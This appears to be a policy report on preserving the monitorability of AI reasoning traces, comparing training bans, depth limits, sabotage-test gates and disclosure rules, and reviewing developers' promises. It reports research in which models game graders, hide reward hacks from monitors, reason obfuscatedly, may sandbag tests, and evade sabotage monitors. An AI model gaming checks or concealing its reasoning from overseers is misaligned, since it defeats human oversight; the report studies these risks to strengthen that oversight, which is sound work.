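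Anthropic disclosed that filters with access to the traces had screened some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data, which came from earlier models' transcripts. A filter that discards transcripts in which a model plans to cheat also removes the cheating in them. But it keeps the transcripts in which a model cheated without mentioning it in the trace, so the next model trains on data in which silent cheating is over-represented.

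Training on unedited traces can also pass habits from older models to newer ones. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older models, which had learned from transcripts of still older ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research worries that models affected by the recent accidents could pass on obfuscated thinking in the same way.

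A ban should cover edits and filters that depend on what the trace reveals. Companies would then have to screen transcripts by their outputs alone. Some bad examples would get through, which is a real but bearable drawback. Banning all model-written traces would go too far, because companies use them to give a new model a starting point. Even requiring that no ancestor model was trained against its traces could force a company to throw away several generations of data. It would be much less burdensome to record which models wrote the data and whether any grader had scored their traces, and this would at least let a company investigate a problem inherited from an earlier model.

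### Penalties for length

A length penalty fails the swap test, because a shorter trace with the same answer scores higher. But each token takes time and money to generate, and a company that could never discourage needlessly long traces would pay for the extra tokens on every request.

The harm depends on how much pressure the company applies in training. In the coin-flip task, Kaufmann and colleagues used a length penalty that forced the model to abbreviate, and a reader could no longer tell for certain what the model was reasoning about. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with a gentler length penalty that took account of whether the answer was correct. Another AI model then gave each trace two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output and one for whether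 an unaided person could follow it. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings.

| Test questions | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed academic subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

These declines are modest, at most about 8%, and the traces stayed mostly readable. But they were measured on exam questions, where the model had no misconduct to leave out of its trace. A model under pressure to save words might drop its remarks about a loophole before its algebra, because the algebra helps it reach the answer.

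Completely banning rewards that depend on trace length would be expensive, and companies would probably abandon that part of the rule first. A better approach is to let the reward depend on the trace's length but on nothing else about it, provided the company measures monitorability before and after training. The measurement matters because a grader that only counts tokens can still push a model into shorthand that monitors can't read.

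### Reasoning shown to users

A company that shows traces to users has reasons to make them polite, tidy and free of dangerous information. The framework of Kaufmann and colleagues distinguishes demands that leave the model free to describe what it is doing, such as a rule about headings, from those that may not, such as a rule against harmful content. Under a rule against harmful content, a model still has to think about poisons to decide how to refuse a request about them, and a model planning something harmful would get a higher reward by leaving the plan out of its trace.

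OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives a reason to avoid even rules that look harmless. It argues that reinforcement learning normally teaches a model that its trace is a private space, where it can think anything without being punished. If that is why models write so freely, any grading of the trace might make them more guarded. In experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues, orthogonal rewards did no damage, which counts against this. But the experiments covered only two tasks, so they can't show what would happen if a company applied dozens of style rules over a long training run.

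The ban can cover both style and safety rules with fairly small drawbacks, because a company can clean up what users see without training the model that does the reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique* proposes a summariser that passes the trace through when it is safe to show and summarises or withholds it when it isn't. It also proposes a short hidden round of reasoning to decide whether the full trace is safe to display. The company pays for some extra computation, and users sometimes don't see the original trace.

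User ratings are a less obvious way for training to affect the trace. If people can read the trace before they rate a response, their ratings partly reflect what they thought of the trace, and training on those ratings fails the swap test. To pass, a company would have to leave such ratings out of its training data or collect ratings only from people who had seen just the answer.

### Messages that double as reasoning

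An AI agent writes commands to software, progress reports to people and instructions to other agents, in addition to its reasoning trace and final answer. Companies need to train how the agent writes these messages, because a false progress report or a dangerous command does harm directly. But a model may also reason in these messages, and what it learns about acceptable writing there can carry over to the trace.

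Redwood Research suspects that this matters more than the accidents. It guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the output and sometimes reason in the output, where training applies. The guess is informed but not based on a controlled experiment.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* supports the general mechanism that the earlier research note examined, in which the effects of supervising outputs spill over to traces. The paper also introduces two countermeasures, which together gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training. So a company may be able to reduce the spillover while still supervising outputs.

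A ban on training against reasoning traces should not cover messages that other people or systems act on. If a company couldn't train on those messages, it couldn't correct an agent that lies to its users, and a cleaner trace is not worth that. But a company could then relabel reasoning as a "message" and train on it freely, so it is better to define the trace as any text that only the model and its overseers use. Under this definition, a private notes file would be part of the trace even though the agent saves it with a software command, while an instruction to another agent would count as output, however much reasoning it contained.

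### Training meant to make traces more informative

All the rewards discussed so far risk making traces less informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues have developed one meant to make them more informative, and it also fails the swap test.

Their objective, which they introduced in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, rewards mutual information between the trace and the output. This is a measure of how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about what the model will do, beyond what the prompt already reveals. To estimate it, the researchers have the model attempt each prompt several times. They then calculate how probable each output is after its own trace, and compare that with its average probability after all the traces in the group. For attempt i in a group of n, the reward is

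rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the probability that the model assigns and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, that part would be zero, because reading the particular trace would have told nobody anything.

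One of their experiments shows why this might help. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, using a grader that wrongly accepted any negative number. A monitor read the traces for signs of cheating, and its verdict formed part of the reward. On a problem about melting snowballs, the model wrote ordinary-looking working that led to one half, then answered −50. The monitor judged the attempt genuine. When the researchers added the mutual-information reward, the model's working again led to one half, and its answer matched. The correct answer was one fifth, so the model was still wrong, but it was no longer cheating.

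Anwar and colleagues prove that high mutual information is necessary for a trace to help a monitor, but not sufficient. A trace might predict the exact code a model will write but give no sign that the code is a cheat, or it might carry the information in a form that only the model can decode.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* adds two safeguards. Training concentrates on the least informative three quarters of the traces, so the model can't increase its reward by improving traces that are already clear. A constraint discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, and so from giving existing words new private meanings. No monitor scores the traces during this training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

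Anwar and colleagues first tried to repair the compressed GPT-OSS-120B. Starting from the version with 200 steps of compression, they recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics they recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability. They describe the method as restoring most or all of what their models had lost, which overstates the mathematics result.

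They also tried to repair a smaller model that had learned to pass visible programming tests, fail hidden ones and conceal this from a monitor. The repair raised the share of hacks the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the constraint, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest attempts. Rewarding longer traces raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so the improvement didn't come from extra words. The monitor still missed more than three fifths of the repaired model's hacks, which is a good reason not to treat repair as a substitute for avoiding the damage.

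An absolute ban would forbid this remedy, because the reward depends on the trace. Korbak and colleagues worried about firm commitments for this kind of reason. The remedy might be important if traces are deteriorating for reasons that restraint alone can't fix, such as inherited habits or pressure from supervised outputs.

Any exception should also be narrow. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to produce traces that look monitorable while keeping the ability to conceal things. After allowing for length, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its traces on the science questions, but they haven't tested the method on a frontier model. A company could also describe almost any grading of traces as an effort to make them clearer. The exception should therefore cover a reward that measures how well the trace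 predicts the output, and exclude one that gives points for sounding candid. It should also exclude combining the objective with a monitor's penalty, as in the snowball experiment, until there is much better evidence that this is safe.

With these exceptions, a workable rule would read:

> For a given prompt and output, no reward, filter or edit in training may depend on the content of the reasoning trace. The trace is any text that only the model and its overseers use. A reward may depend on the trace's length, or on how well the trace predicts the output, if the company discloses this and measures monitorability before and after, using tests kept out of training.

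## Four forms the commitment could take, and how each could be checked

A ban on training against traces leaves a company free to choose any architecture, so other proposals regulate the model's design, its test results, or what the company publishes. The proposals differ considerably in when a breach would be discovered. A company can check a design before it pays for training, and a training method while training runs, but it can test a model only once the model exists and people want to use it.

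### A ban on training against traces

The rule drafted above can serve as the clause for a training ban. It would cover penalties like the one in OpenAI's experiment and the accidental exposures at Google and Anthropic, but not the effects of supervising outputs, gradual drift away from English, or changes in architecture.

A company could also get round the ban without changing a reward, by adjusting its training recipe until the monitor's alerts stop. Redwood Research counts this kind of iteration among the pressures that AI development routinely puts on visible signs of misbehaviour. A ban could require companies to log such changes, but it could hardly forbid them, because monitoring is meant to help companies find and fix problems in their training environments.

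The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, has proposed softer wording. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", all else equal. That commitment would be hard to break, because real training runs always involve tradeoffs that a developer could cite to justify an exception.

### A limit on latent reasoning

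A rule against all unwritten reasoning would ban every language model, since each one computes something between one token and the next. A design rule therefore needs a limit on unwritten reasoning and a way to measure it. The best-developed candidate measure is opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced. It counts the operations on a model's longest path between pieces of readable text. Operations that run in parallel don't lengthen the path. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

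Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research concentrated on what counts as readable. In the full version that Redwood published, a token breaks the path only if the model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating human material, the tokens' vocabulary has not changed since then, and nobody has modified the model to treat the text as a code for some other kind of data.

For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

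depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Here width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, context is how many tokens it can read at once, and the brackets mean rounding up. In a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 (2¹²) and a context of 1,048,576 tokens (2²⁰), each layer adds 4 × 12 + 20 + 17 = 85 operations to the path. The table compares this model with two variants that use the same layers.

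| Design | Calculation | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 × 85 | 5,100 |
| All 60 layers looped four times per token | 4 × 5,100 | 20,400 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning with no text | 1,000 × 5,100 | 5,100,000 |

The ordinary model's depth stays at about 5,100 however long its trace grows, because every written token breaks the path.

Redwood Research found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in text. It estimates that ordinary scaling multiplies depth by about 1.22 a year, doubling it every three to four years. A cap could therefore leave room for years of normal growth and still be hundreds of times below the depth of full latent reasoning. Looped models are harder to classify. A 60-layer model that loops twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, and it would be odd to ban one and allow the other.

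A clause might read:

> The company will not train or use a general-purpose model whose opaque serial depth exceeds three times that of a named open model. It will calculate both depths by the same published method, over a whole task, and will count any memory or message that passes between models in a form other than readable text.

The factor of three is arbitrary, but using a ratio to an open model removes most of a company's freedom to lower its reported depth through its choice of method. Redwood Research calculated by hand that Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters has a depth of at most 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a bound of 4,490 for the same model. Both are valid upper bounds. They differ because the teams used different rules for what counts as one operation and didn't search equally hard for shortcuts. A company that could choose its own method could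 therefore more than halve its reported depth without changing the model.

A more elaborate trick is to train a translator that turns a model's internal numbers into English-looking passages and back again. Every step would technically pass through text, but the text would carry a private code. Redwood Research's definition excludes this, but somebody has to judge that the words have become a code. A company could also use a deep model to write training data for a shallow one. The shallow model would pass, but it might have learned a skill from the deep model that it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary prose. Redwood Research recommends that companies disclose when they train a model this way.

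The measure also produces false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, runs a repetitive normalisation routine twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run takes about 100 operations. This adds about 12,200 to the model's depth, though each run handles only 16 numbers and contains nothing the model learned. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition.

A more serious objection is that depth may predict unwritten reasoning poorly. After OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". An independent tester then measured how long a chain of simple arithmetic OpenAI's models could handle without a trace before their success rate fell to half. Astra's limit was about seven times GPT-4's and about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next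 best OpenAI model. Some of this lead came from statistical tricks that let Astra predict the final value without doing every step. On versions designed to defeat these tricks, all the models did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

Astra may make better use of the depth it has. Depth limits how much step-by-step reasoning a design allows in one pass, but a company can train a model to do more of that reasoning within the same limit. In that case, no depth cap would have caught Astra.

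Alternatively, OpenAI's figure may have missed hidden paths that run across tokens. In the looped model that Geiping and colleagues built, the early loops for one token can read stored results from the late loops for previous tokens. The hidden path can then lengthen with every token, even if each token gets only a few loops. A per-token figure would miss this, so the clause specifies a figure for the whole task. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design, or GPT-4's, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability.

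A depth cap looks strong against a wholesale move to latent reasoning but weak against two- or threefold increases in depth, which companies may make first. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind favour more flexibility in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, companies would preserve transparent architectures, and any company that departed from written reasoning would have to show that monitorability hadn't suffered. The design rule would then depend on a test of monitorability.

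### A gate based on test results

In mid-2026 Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the July 2025 position paper, proposed relying on the test alone. Hubinger hoped that believers in trace monitoring and sceptics could both accept the argument, which runs as follows:

1. AI companies publish risk reports on their models. The most important argument in these reports is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor or an audit catching them.
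2. That argument currently depends on readable traces. Sabotage is difficult enough that models have to work out the details in writing, and they are still poor at controlling what they write.
3. Latent reasoning and training against traces are therefore harmful almost entirely because they would make sabotage easier to hide.
4. Defenders of these methods mostly argue that oversight would survive them. Grading the trace might encourage a model to write more of its reasoning down, and researchers might learn to read a model's internal numbers directly. If either is true, tests of monitoring should show it.

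Hubinger concluded that companies should agree on the result they need and leave the method open. As a clause:

> The company will use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when pushed to do its best. The monitor may use any technique the company uses in practice.

The tests would resemble SHADE-Arena, with a monitor about as capable as the model. They would measure whether the model could evade the monitor, regardless of whether it would do so by default. A company that failed the tests could improve its monitor or undo whatever had made the traces less informative. Hubinger didn't expect a full ban at first and suggested starting with a joint statement by the companies or a transparency measure.

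The gate would cover causes of unusable traces that nobody had thought to prohibit. If ordinary scaling made traces useless, the gate would still apply and would push companies towards other ways of overseeing their models. But a company could also fail because its model had become more capable, without having done anything to its traces. Some participants in the discussion liked the idea of such a cap, but a company deciding whether to sign might not.

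One reply tentatively favored the gate over no commitment, but preferred a rule on architecture to either. Its author argued that a dispute over the gate is hard to win once the model exists. By then, many people would have worked on the model and there would be strong incentives to ship it. Staff would argue about how hard the testers should have pushed the model and whether the results applied to real use, and the same arguments would recur with every model. Returning to an older design and retraining is extremely expensive, so the likely outcome is a half-measure, such as light extra training to "fix" monitorability, followed by another dispute about whether it worked.

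The reply also argued that sabotage tests cover only a few behaviours that people already know to look for. An overseer who reads traces can notice behaviour nobody had thought to test for. A company that relied on the tests alone would therefore overestimate its safety. The reply added that latent reasoning might make the worst kinds of misalignment, such as scheming, more likely to arise, which would undercut Hubinger's third premise.

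Hubinger answered that once a test has clearly shown that a new design damages monitorability, it should be easier to keep that design out of the next training run than to persuade a company to give it up on theoretical grounds.

The critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would arrive in time. It may be impossible to produce before the model is trained, and it may be weak even afterwards, because a new design might improve unwritten reasoning only slightly at first but make it improve faster with each generation. If that ability grows by 20% per generation under the old design and 40% under the new one, the new design is ahead by only about 17% after one generation, which a noisy test could easily miss. After four generations it is ahead by about 85%, and by then the company may have built its software and research around it. The critic therefore thought the best time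 to have the argument was before companies had invested heavily, while political interest was high.

GPT-6 Astra supports the critic's view more than Hubinger's, though not conclusively. OpenAI measured a substantial fall in monitorability, published the finding and released the model anyway. It hadn't committed to a release gate, so nobody knows whether it would have honored one. Hubinger's claim was also about the next training run, which the evidence from Astra could still influence.

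The gate is also hard to apply. The clause sets no numerical threshold for "still fails", so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview's 3.8% on SHADE-Arena is a pass. Small tests can't measure low success rates precisely enough to help, since a model that fails all 100 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%.

"Pushed to do its best" is even easier to dispute. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes several levels of effort. Testers could tell the model to avoid the monitor, search for the prompt that works best, or train the model to evade monitoring. Some training is needed because a model might deliberately do badly on the test, but heavy training could teach the model an ability it would never otherwise have had. Hubinger thought testers could start by training models directly on the tasks and, once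 that became too strict, roughly match the pressure in the test to the pressure the model met in its real training. A company that wanted to pass could argue for the gentlest version each time.

Passing a gate also proves little if the monitor tested isn't the one in use. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents involved in the 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if it had been running. A gate should therefore require the company to run the monitor it tested on all of the model's work.

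### A promise to disclose evidence

In a three-part proposal from September 2026, Redwood Research leaves companies free to choose their designs but asks them to share what they know about the consequences.

Companies would regularly report how much latent reasoning their designs allow, preferably as the spread of opaque serial depth across all their near-frontier models. Redwood Research defines near-frontier models as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Stopping a poorly monitorable design is much easier at the prototype stage. Companies should also say whether their agents exchange internal numbers, because sharing stored computations can allow hidden communication while barely increasing depth.

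Companies would also publish evidence on monitorability about every six months and let outside experts see the unredacted results. The experts would check that the company had described its experiments accurately, run further experiments of their own, and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. In addition to sabotage tests, Redwood Research suggests looking at real misbehaviour from deployment and identifying the largest reasoning steps that the model never wrote down. This partly addresses the complaint that tests cover only known behaviours.

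Finally, each company would publish a policy on designs that could allow much more latent reasoning. It would explain how the company identifies such a design, what evidence would show that the design is harmless, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research also wants to know roughly what share of research computing and how many researchers a company devotes to these designs, which would give outsiders some warning before a finished model appears.

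Instead of depth, a company could measure how much a new method improves its models' ability without a reasoning trace, compared with their overall ability. A disproportionate rise in ability without a trace would suggest more latent reasoning, whatever the cause. This addresses the problem raised by the arithmetic results on Astra better than any refinement of depth, because it measures the reasoning itself. Unlike depth, it requires a trained model.

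A disclosure clause could combine these requests:

> Every six months, and with each major release, the company will publish its monitorability results, the depth of its most capable models relative to a named open model, and any training that exposed reasoning traces to a grader. These reports will also cover models used only inside the company. An independent reviewer will see the unredacted results and publish its own findings.

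Disclosing test results would reveal a gradual decline that a pass mark might hide until the model failed. It would also weaken the incentive to rig a test, since a bad score would no longer block a release. The critic of Hubinger's gate liked disclosure partly for this reason and partly because it allows tests that are too experimental to have a pass mark, such as testing whether auditors can find a fault that another team has planted in a model.

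The weakness of disclosure is that a company can publish bad results and carry on, as OpenAI did. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. They still think disclosure could help companies coordinate, because each may be more willing to accept the drawbacks of keeping traces readable if it can see that its rivals are doing the same.

A company could also game disclosure by choosing flattering tests. Davies and Bearman propose one item to report for each of their five conditions for monitoring. For the first condition, that the model needs its trace, the item is outside access to raw traces and relevant details of the architecture. They don't prescribe particular tests, partly so that companies can't train their models to pass them. In their audit, they judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fully reported how much reading the trace helps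 a monitor beyond watching actions alone, and partly reported the other four items. But with no prescribed tests, the companies used different tasks, conditions and metrics, so even the fully reported figures are hard to compare. A small set of common tests, alongside others that each company chooses, would probably work better than complete freedom.

The wording can also let a company stop reporting without breaking its commitment. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results only "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer" in its safety strategy. Under that condition, OpenAI could stop reporting once traces became too uninformative to rely on, which is when outsiders would most want the results. A commitment to report for a fixed period, with a review date, would be safer.

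### What an outsider could check

Some of these checks require much more access than others.

| Promise | What a reviewer would need | Could the company keep its trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| No training against traces | Grader code and a random sample of training logs | Only partly |
| A limit on depth | Interviews with engineers, a channel for whistleblowers and a relative depth figure | Largely |
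| A results gate | The model, its raw traces and the monitor, ideally with permission to train the model further | The design, but not the traces |
| Disclosure | Unredacted results and the chance to repeat some tests | Largely, with redactions |

The depth limit is the easiest to check discreetly. Redwood Research argues that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report concerns to the reviewer could be enough, without the reviewer seeing the architecture. This is plausible because building a looped model is a deliberate choice that many engineers would know about, and a company that lied would have to rely on all of them to keep quiet. A figure such as "twice the depth of this open model" also gives competitors little they could copy. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was less useful because outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth either.

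Interviews work much less well for the training ban, because employees can't report an error they haven't noticed. Redwood Research says the error that exposed Mythos Preview's traces "went unnoticed for a long time". A whistleblower could expose a deliberate breach, but finding an accidental one requires searching the logs. The swap test is a partial solution. A reviewer could choose finished attempts at random, have the company's staff run the grader with different traces, and see only the resulting scores. The reviewer would still need a way to confirm that this was the grader used in training. Davies and Bearman left training pressure out of their five items partly because outsiders often can't verify it and companies regard details of their training as highly sensitive.

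To check a gate, a reviewer has to run the model and read its raw traces. Companies have reasons to object, since competitors could train their own models on leaked traces, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to governments, accredited researchers, evaluators who work inside the company, and independent verification organisations. There is some precedent in a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In early 2026, participating companies gave METR access to internal models and their raw traces on agreed terms.

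Members of the public can do a little checking without special access. The arithmetic test that raised doubts about Astra's depth used only the service that OpenAI sells. When the same tester tried it on two of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's system blocked the requests as apparent reverse engineering. Such testing depends on the company's terms of use, and it can't cover a model that the company keeps internal.

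Even a reviewer with full access needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is "putting the cart before the horse", because companies don't yet make standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, which would provide the evidence needed to set a sensible pass mark later. There is less reason to delay a depth limit, because it doesn't depend on settling how to measure safety.

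Someone also has to employ the reviewers. Delaney, Guest and Araujo addressed this in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that published Davies and Bearman's work. They considered verification for voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, and argued that the choice among these depends on how much it costs companies to stay monitorable. Whatever the cost, they recommend that governments set up the means of verification before any policy requires it. Recruiting trusted reviewers and negotiating access takes time, and a policy window could close before a government starting from nothing had finished.

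## What developers have promised so far, and which laws could hold them to it

OpenAI appears to have made more specific public promises about reasoning traces than any other major developer, but each promise leaves the company a lot of freedom. Other companies have mostly described what they do now, or have made no known promise about traces. No US or EU law seems to require developers to keep traces monitorable. But some laws punish false statements or make companies follow their own published safety plans, so whether anyone could enforce a promise depends largely on its wording and on which document contains it.

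### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI set out its policy on training in April 2026 in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which says the company would "aim to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". OpenAI would not break this commitment if it tried to avoid such pressure and failed. The word "strong" also leaves room for a small penalty on untidy traces, which the rule drafted earlier would forbid. Because of the word "directly", the commitment doesn't cover pressure that spills over from training on answers.

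OpenAI's use of the word "aim" is defensible. Anthropic's errors showed that a company can expose traces to a grader without knowing it, so no company can honestly guarantee that it never will. But OpenAI could still have promised to report such accidents.

OpenAI's promise to publish test results is firmer, despite the condition discussed earlier. OpenAI "will report" monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, and Guan and colleagues also added results to the cards of four older models. OpenAI kept this promise even when the results were bad. The card for GPT-6 Astra reported a substantial fall in monitorability. However, the promise wouldn't cover a model without a system card, and OpenAI may never publish one for a model it uses only internally.

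OpenAI can also change how it calculates the results, as it did in the same April post. Some of its tests plant a hint in a question and ask whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the hint influenced the answer. If the hint rarely has an effect, most of the apparent effects are noise, and the monitor loses points for missing influences that weren't there. The new method runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. It uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint had a real effect, and the rest to score the monitor. In an earlier study, monitorability on one test had seemed to fall late in a training run. Under the new method, those late results counted as too unreliable to report. The correction looks right, and Guan and colleagues published the code for it. But a promise to report results is weaker if the company can also decide which results count, so a stronger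 version would keep some tests fixed for several years.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains what looks like the toughest promise. OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". As Gizmodo pointed out, the company didn't explain how it might define the limit. The rest of the wording is loose too:

- "Further" takes Astra's reduced monitorability as the starting point.
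- "Monitoring" covers any method. OpenAI adds that it could use activation monitoring, which reads a model's internal numbers, or "confessions", in place of traces.
- OpenAI could go past the limit if it had "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning evidence that a model behaves well in situations unlike its training.

OpenAI could therefore give up readable traces entirely and still keep this promise. That is defensible, since traces matter only as a means of oversight, and Hubinger also wanted to leave the method open. But Hubinger's gate required the company to achieve a specific result.

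OpenAI said in the card that it would share more about its approach in the coming months. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) called monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also concluded that models will be harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. If that forecast is right, trace monitoring may stop being an important layer of OpenAI's strategy, and the promise to report results would lapse.

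OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls preserving trace monitorability "a core goal of the research program". This goal guides researchers' work but doesn't bind the executives who decide what to train and release.

OpenAI can amend all of these texts without asking anyone. It revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, mainly to correct test results, clarify descriptions and add new products, and listed the changes in a public log. A log like this would at least let outsiders notice if a promise changed.

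### The other developers and their industry body

Of the remaining developers, Google has gone furthest. In its October 2026 account of Gemini 4 Argon, it explained why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is a clear statement of current practice, but Google could change the practice at any time without breaking a promise. Shah and Dragan, who are both employees, argue for preserving transparent architectures in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, but the essay doesn't commit their employer.

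Anthropic has published details of its training errors, which is more than most companies have done, but those reports describe past training and contain no commitments about future training. Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have made no known public promise about training on traces. This doesn't show that they train against traces, but if they did, they would not be breaking any known public promise.

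The closest developers have come to a common position is the January 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Besides the advice on "nice" traces quoted earlier, the brief recommends that developers publish monitorability tests, prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature.

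The preference about design applies only "all else equal" and "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". The Forum doesn't name anyone to judge when that has happened. To illustrate the last recommendation, it suggests that a developer might turn down a change that would slightly improve a model but make its traces much harder to read. Companies will be tempted by changes that improve a model a lot and make its traces somewhat harder to read, and this easy case gives them no guidance on those.

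The Forum also describes its recommendations as "one consideration among many", which other considerations may override. Its example is process supervision, which rewards a model for sound reasoning steps as well as good results. This might improve safety, but it may require training the trace. Korbak and colleagues had the same concern. A narrow exception could address it, but the Forum's wording allows any competing consideration to override the norm.

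The brief also declines to recommend that developers show traces to the public, because they might then clean the traces up.

| Developer | Words used | Strength | What it covers | Exceptions | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on training | "Aim to avoid" strong, direct pressure | Aim | Training on traces | Weak or indirect pressure | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, on reporting | "Will report" monitorability results | Conditional promise | System cards for future frontier reasoning models | Lapses if traces stop being an important safety layer | OpenAI |
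| OpenAI, on further decline | "Will not accept" decline "beyond a limit" | Conditional promise | Monitoring by any method | Limit undefined; other evidence of alignment can replace it | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning | Statement of practice | Penalties on traces | None stated | Google |
| Anthropic | Discloses past exposures of traces to graders | Account of past training | The models in its reports | No known promise about future training | Anthropic |
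| Meta | No known promise on traces | None | – | – | – |
| xAI | No known promise on traces | None | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other main Chinese developers | No known promise on traces | None | – | – | – |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Prefer", "all else equal" | Recommendation that names no company as bound | Training, design, testing and decisions | Any overriding consideration | The Forum |

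### What companies disclose anyway

Companies publish more than they have promised to. In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Davies and Bearman ask developers to give outsiders access to traces and to report four indicators, which match the last four of their five conditions for monitoring: naturalness (readable language), faithfulness (to the model's actual computation), detection, and uplift (what reading the trace adds to watching actions alone).

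The Astra card shows how a company can measure uplift, meaning how much the trace adds to monitoring. OpenAI tested one monitor that was given only the trace, another that was given only the actions and outputs, and a third that was given everything. The uplift is the difference in performance between the last two.

No company in Davies and Bearman's audit reported the full set of indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer. A company would therefore find it hard to argue that any single indicator is impossible to measure or too sensitive to publish. The audit is weaker evidence that the reporting will continue, because a company that reports voluntarily can stop when the numbers become embarrassing.

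### No joint promise on traces

As of early December 2026, developers appear to have made no joint commitment to protect reasoning traces. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, had urged Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industrywide monitorability standard.

The companies did sign a broader agreement that month. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

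1. internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment
2. an internal team to check that those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three

As reported, the accord has no clause on reasoning traces, so a company could satisfy its first layer by monitoring only its models' actions. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

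The signatories have since added dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

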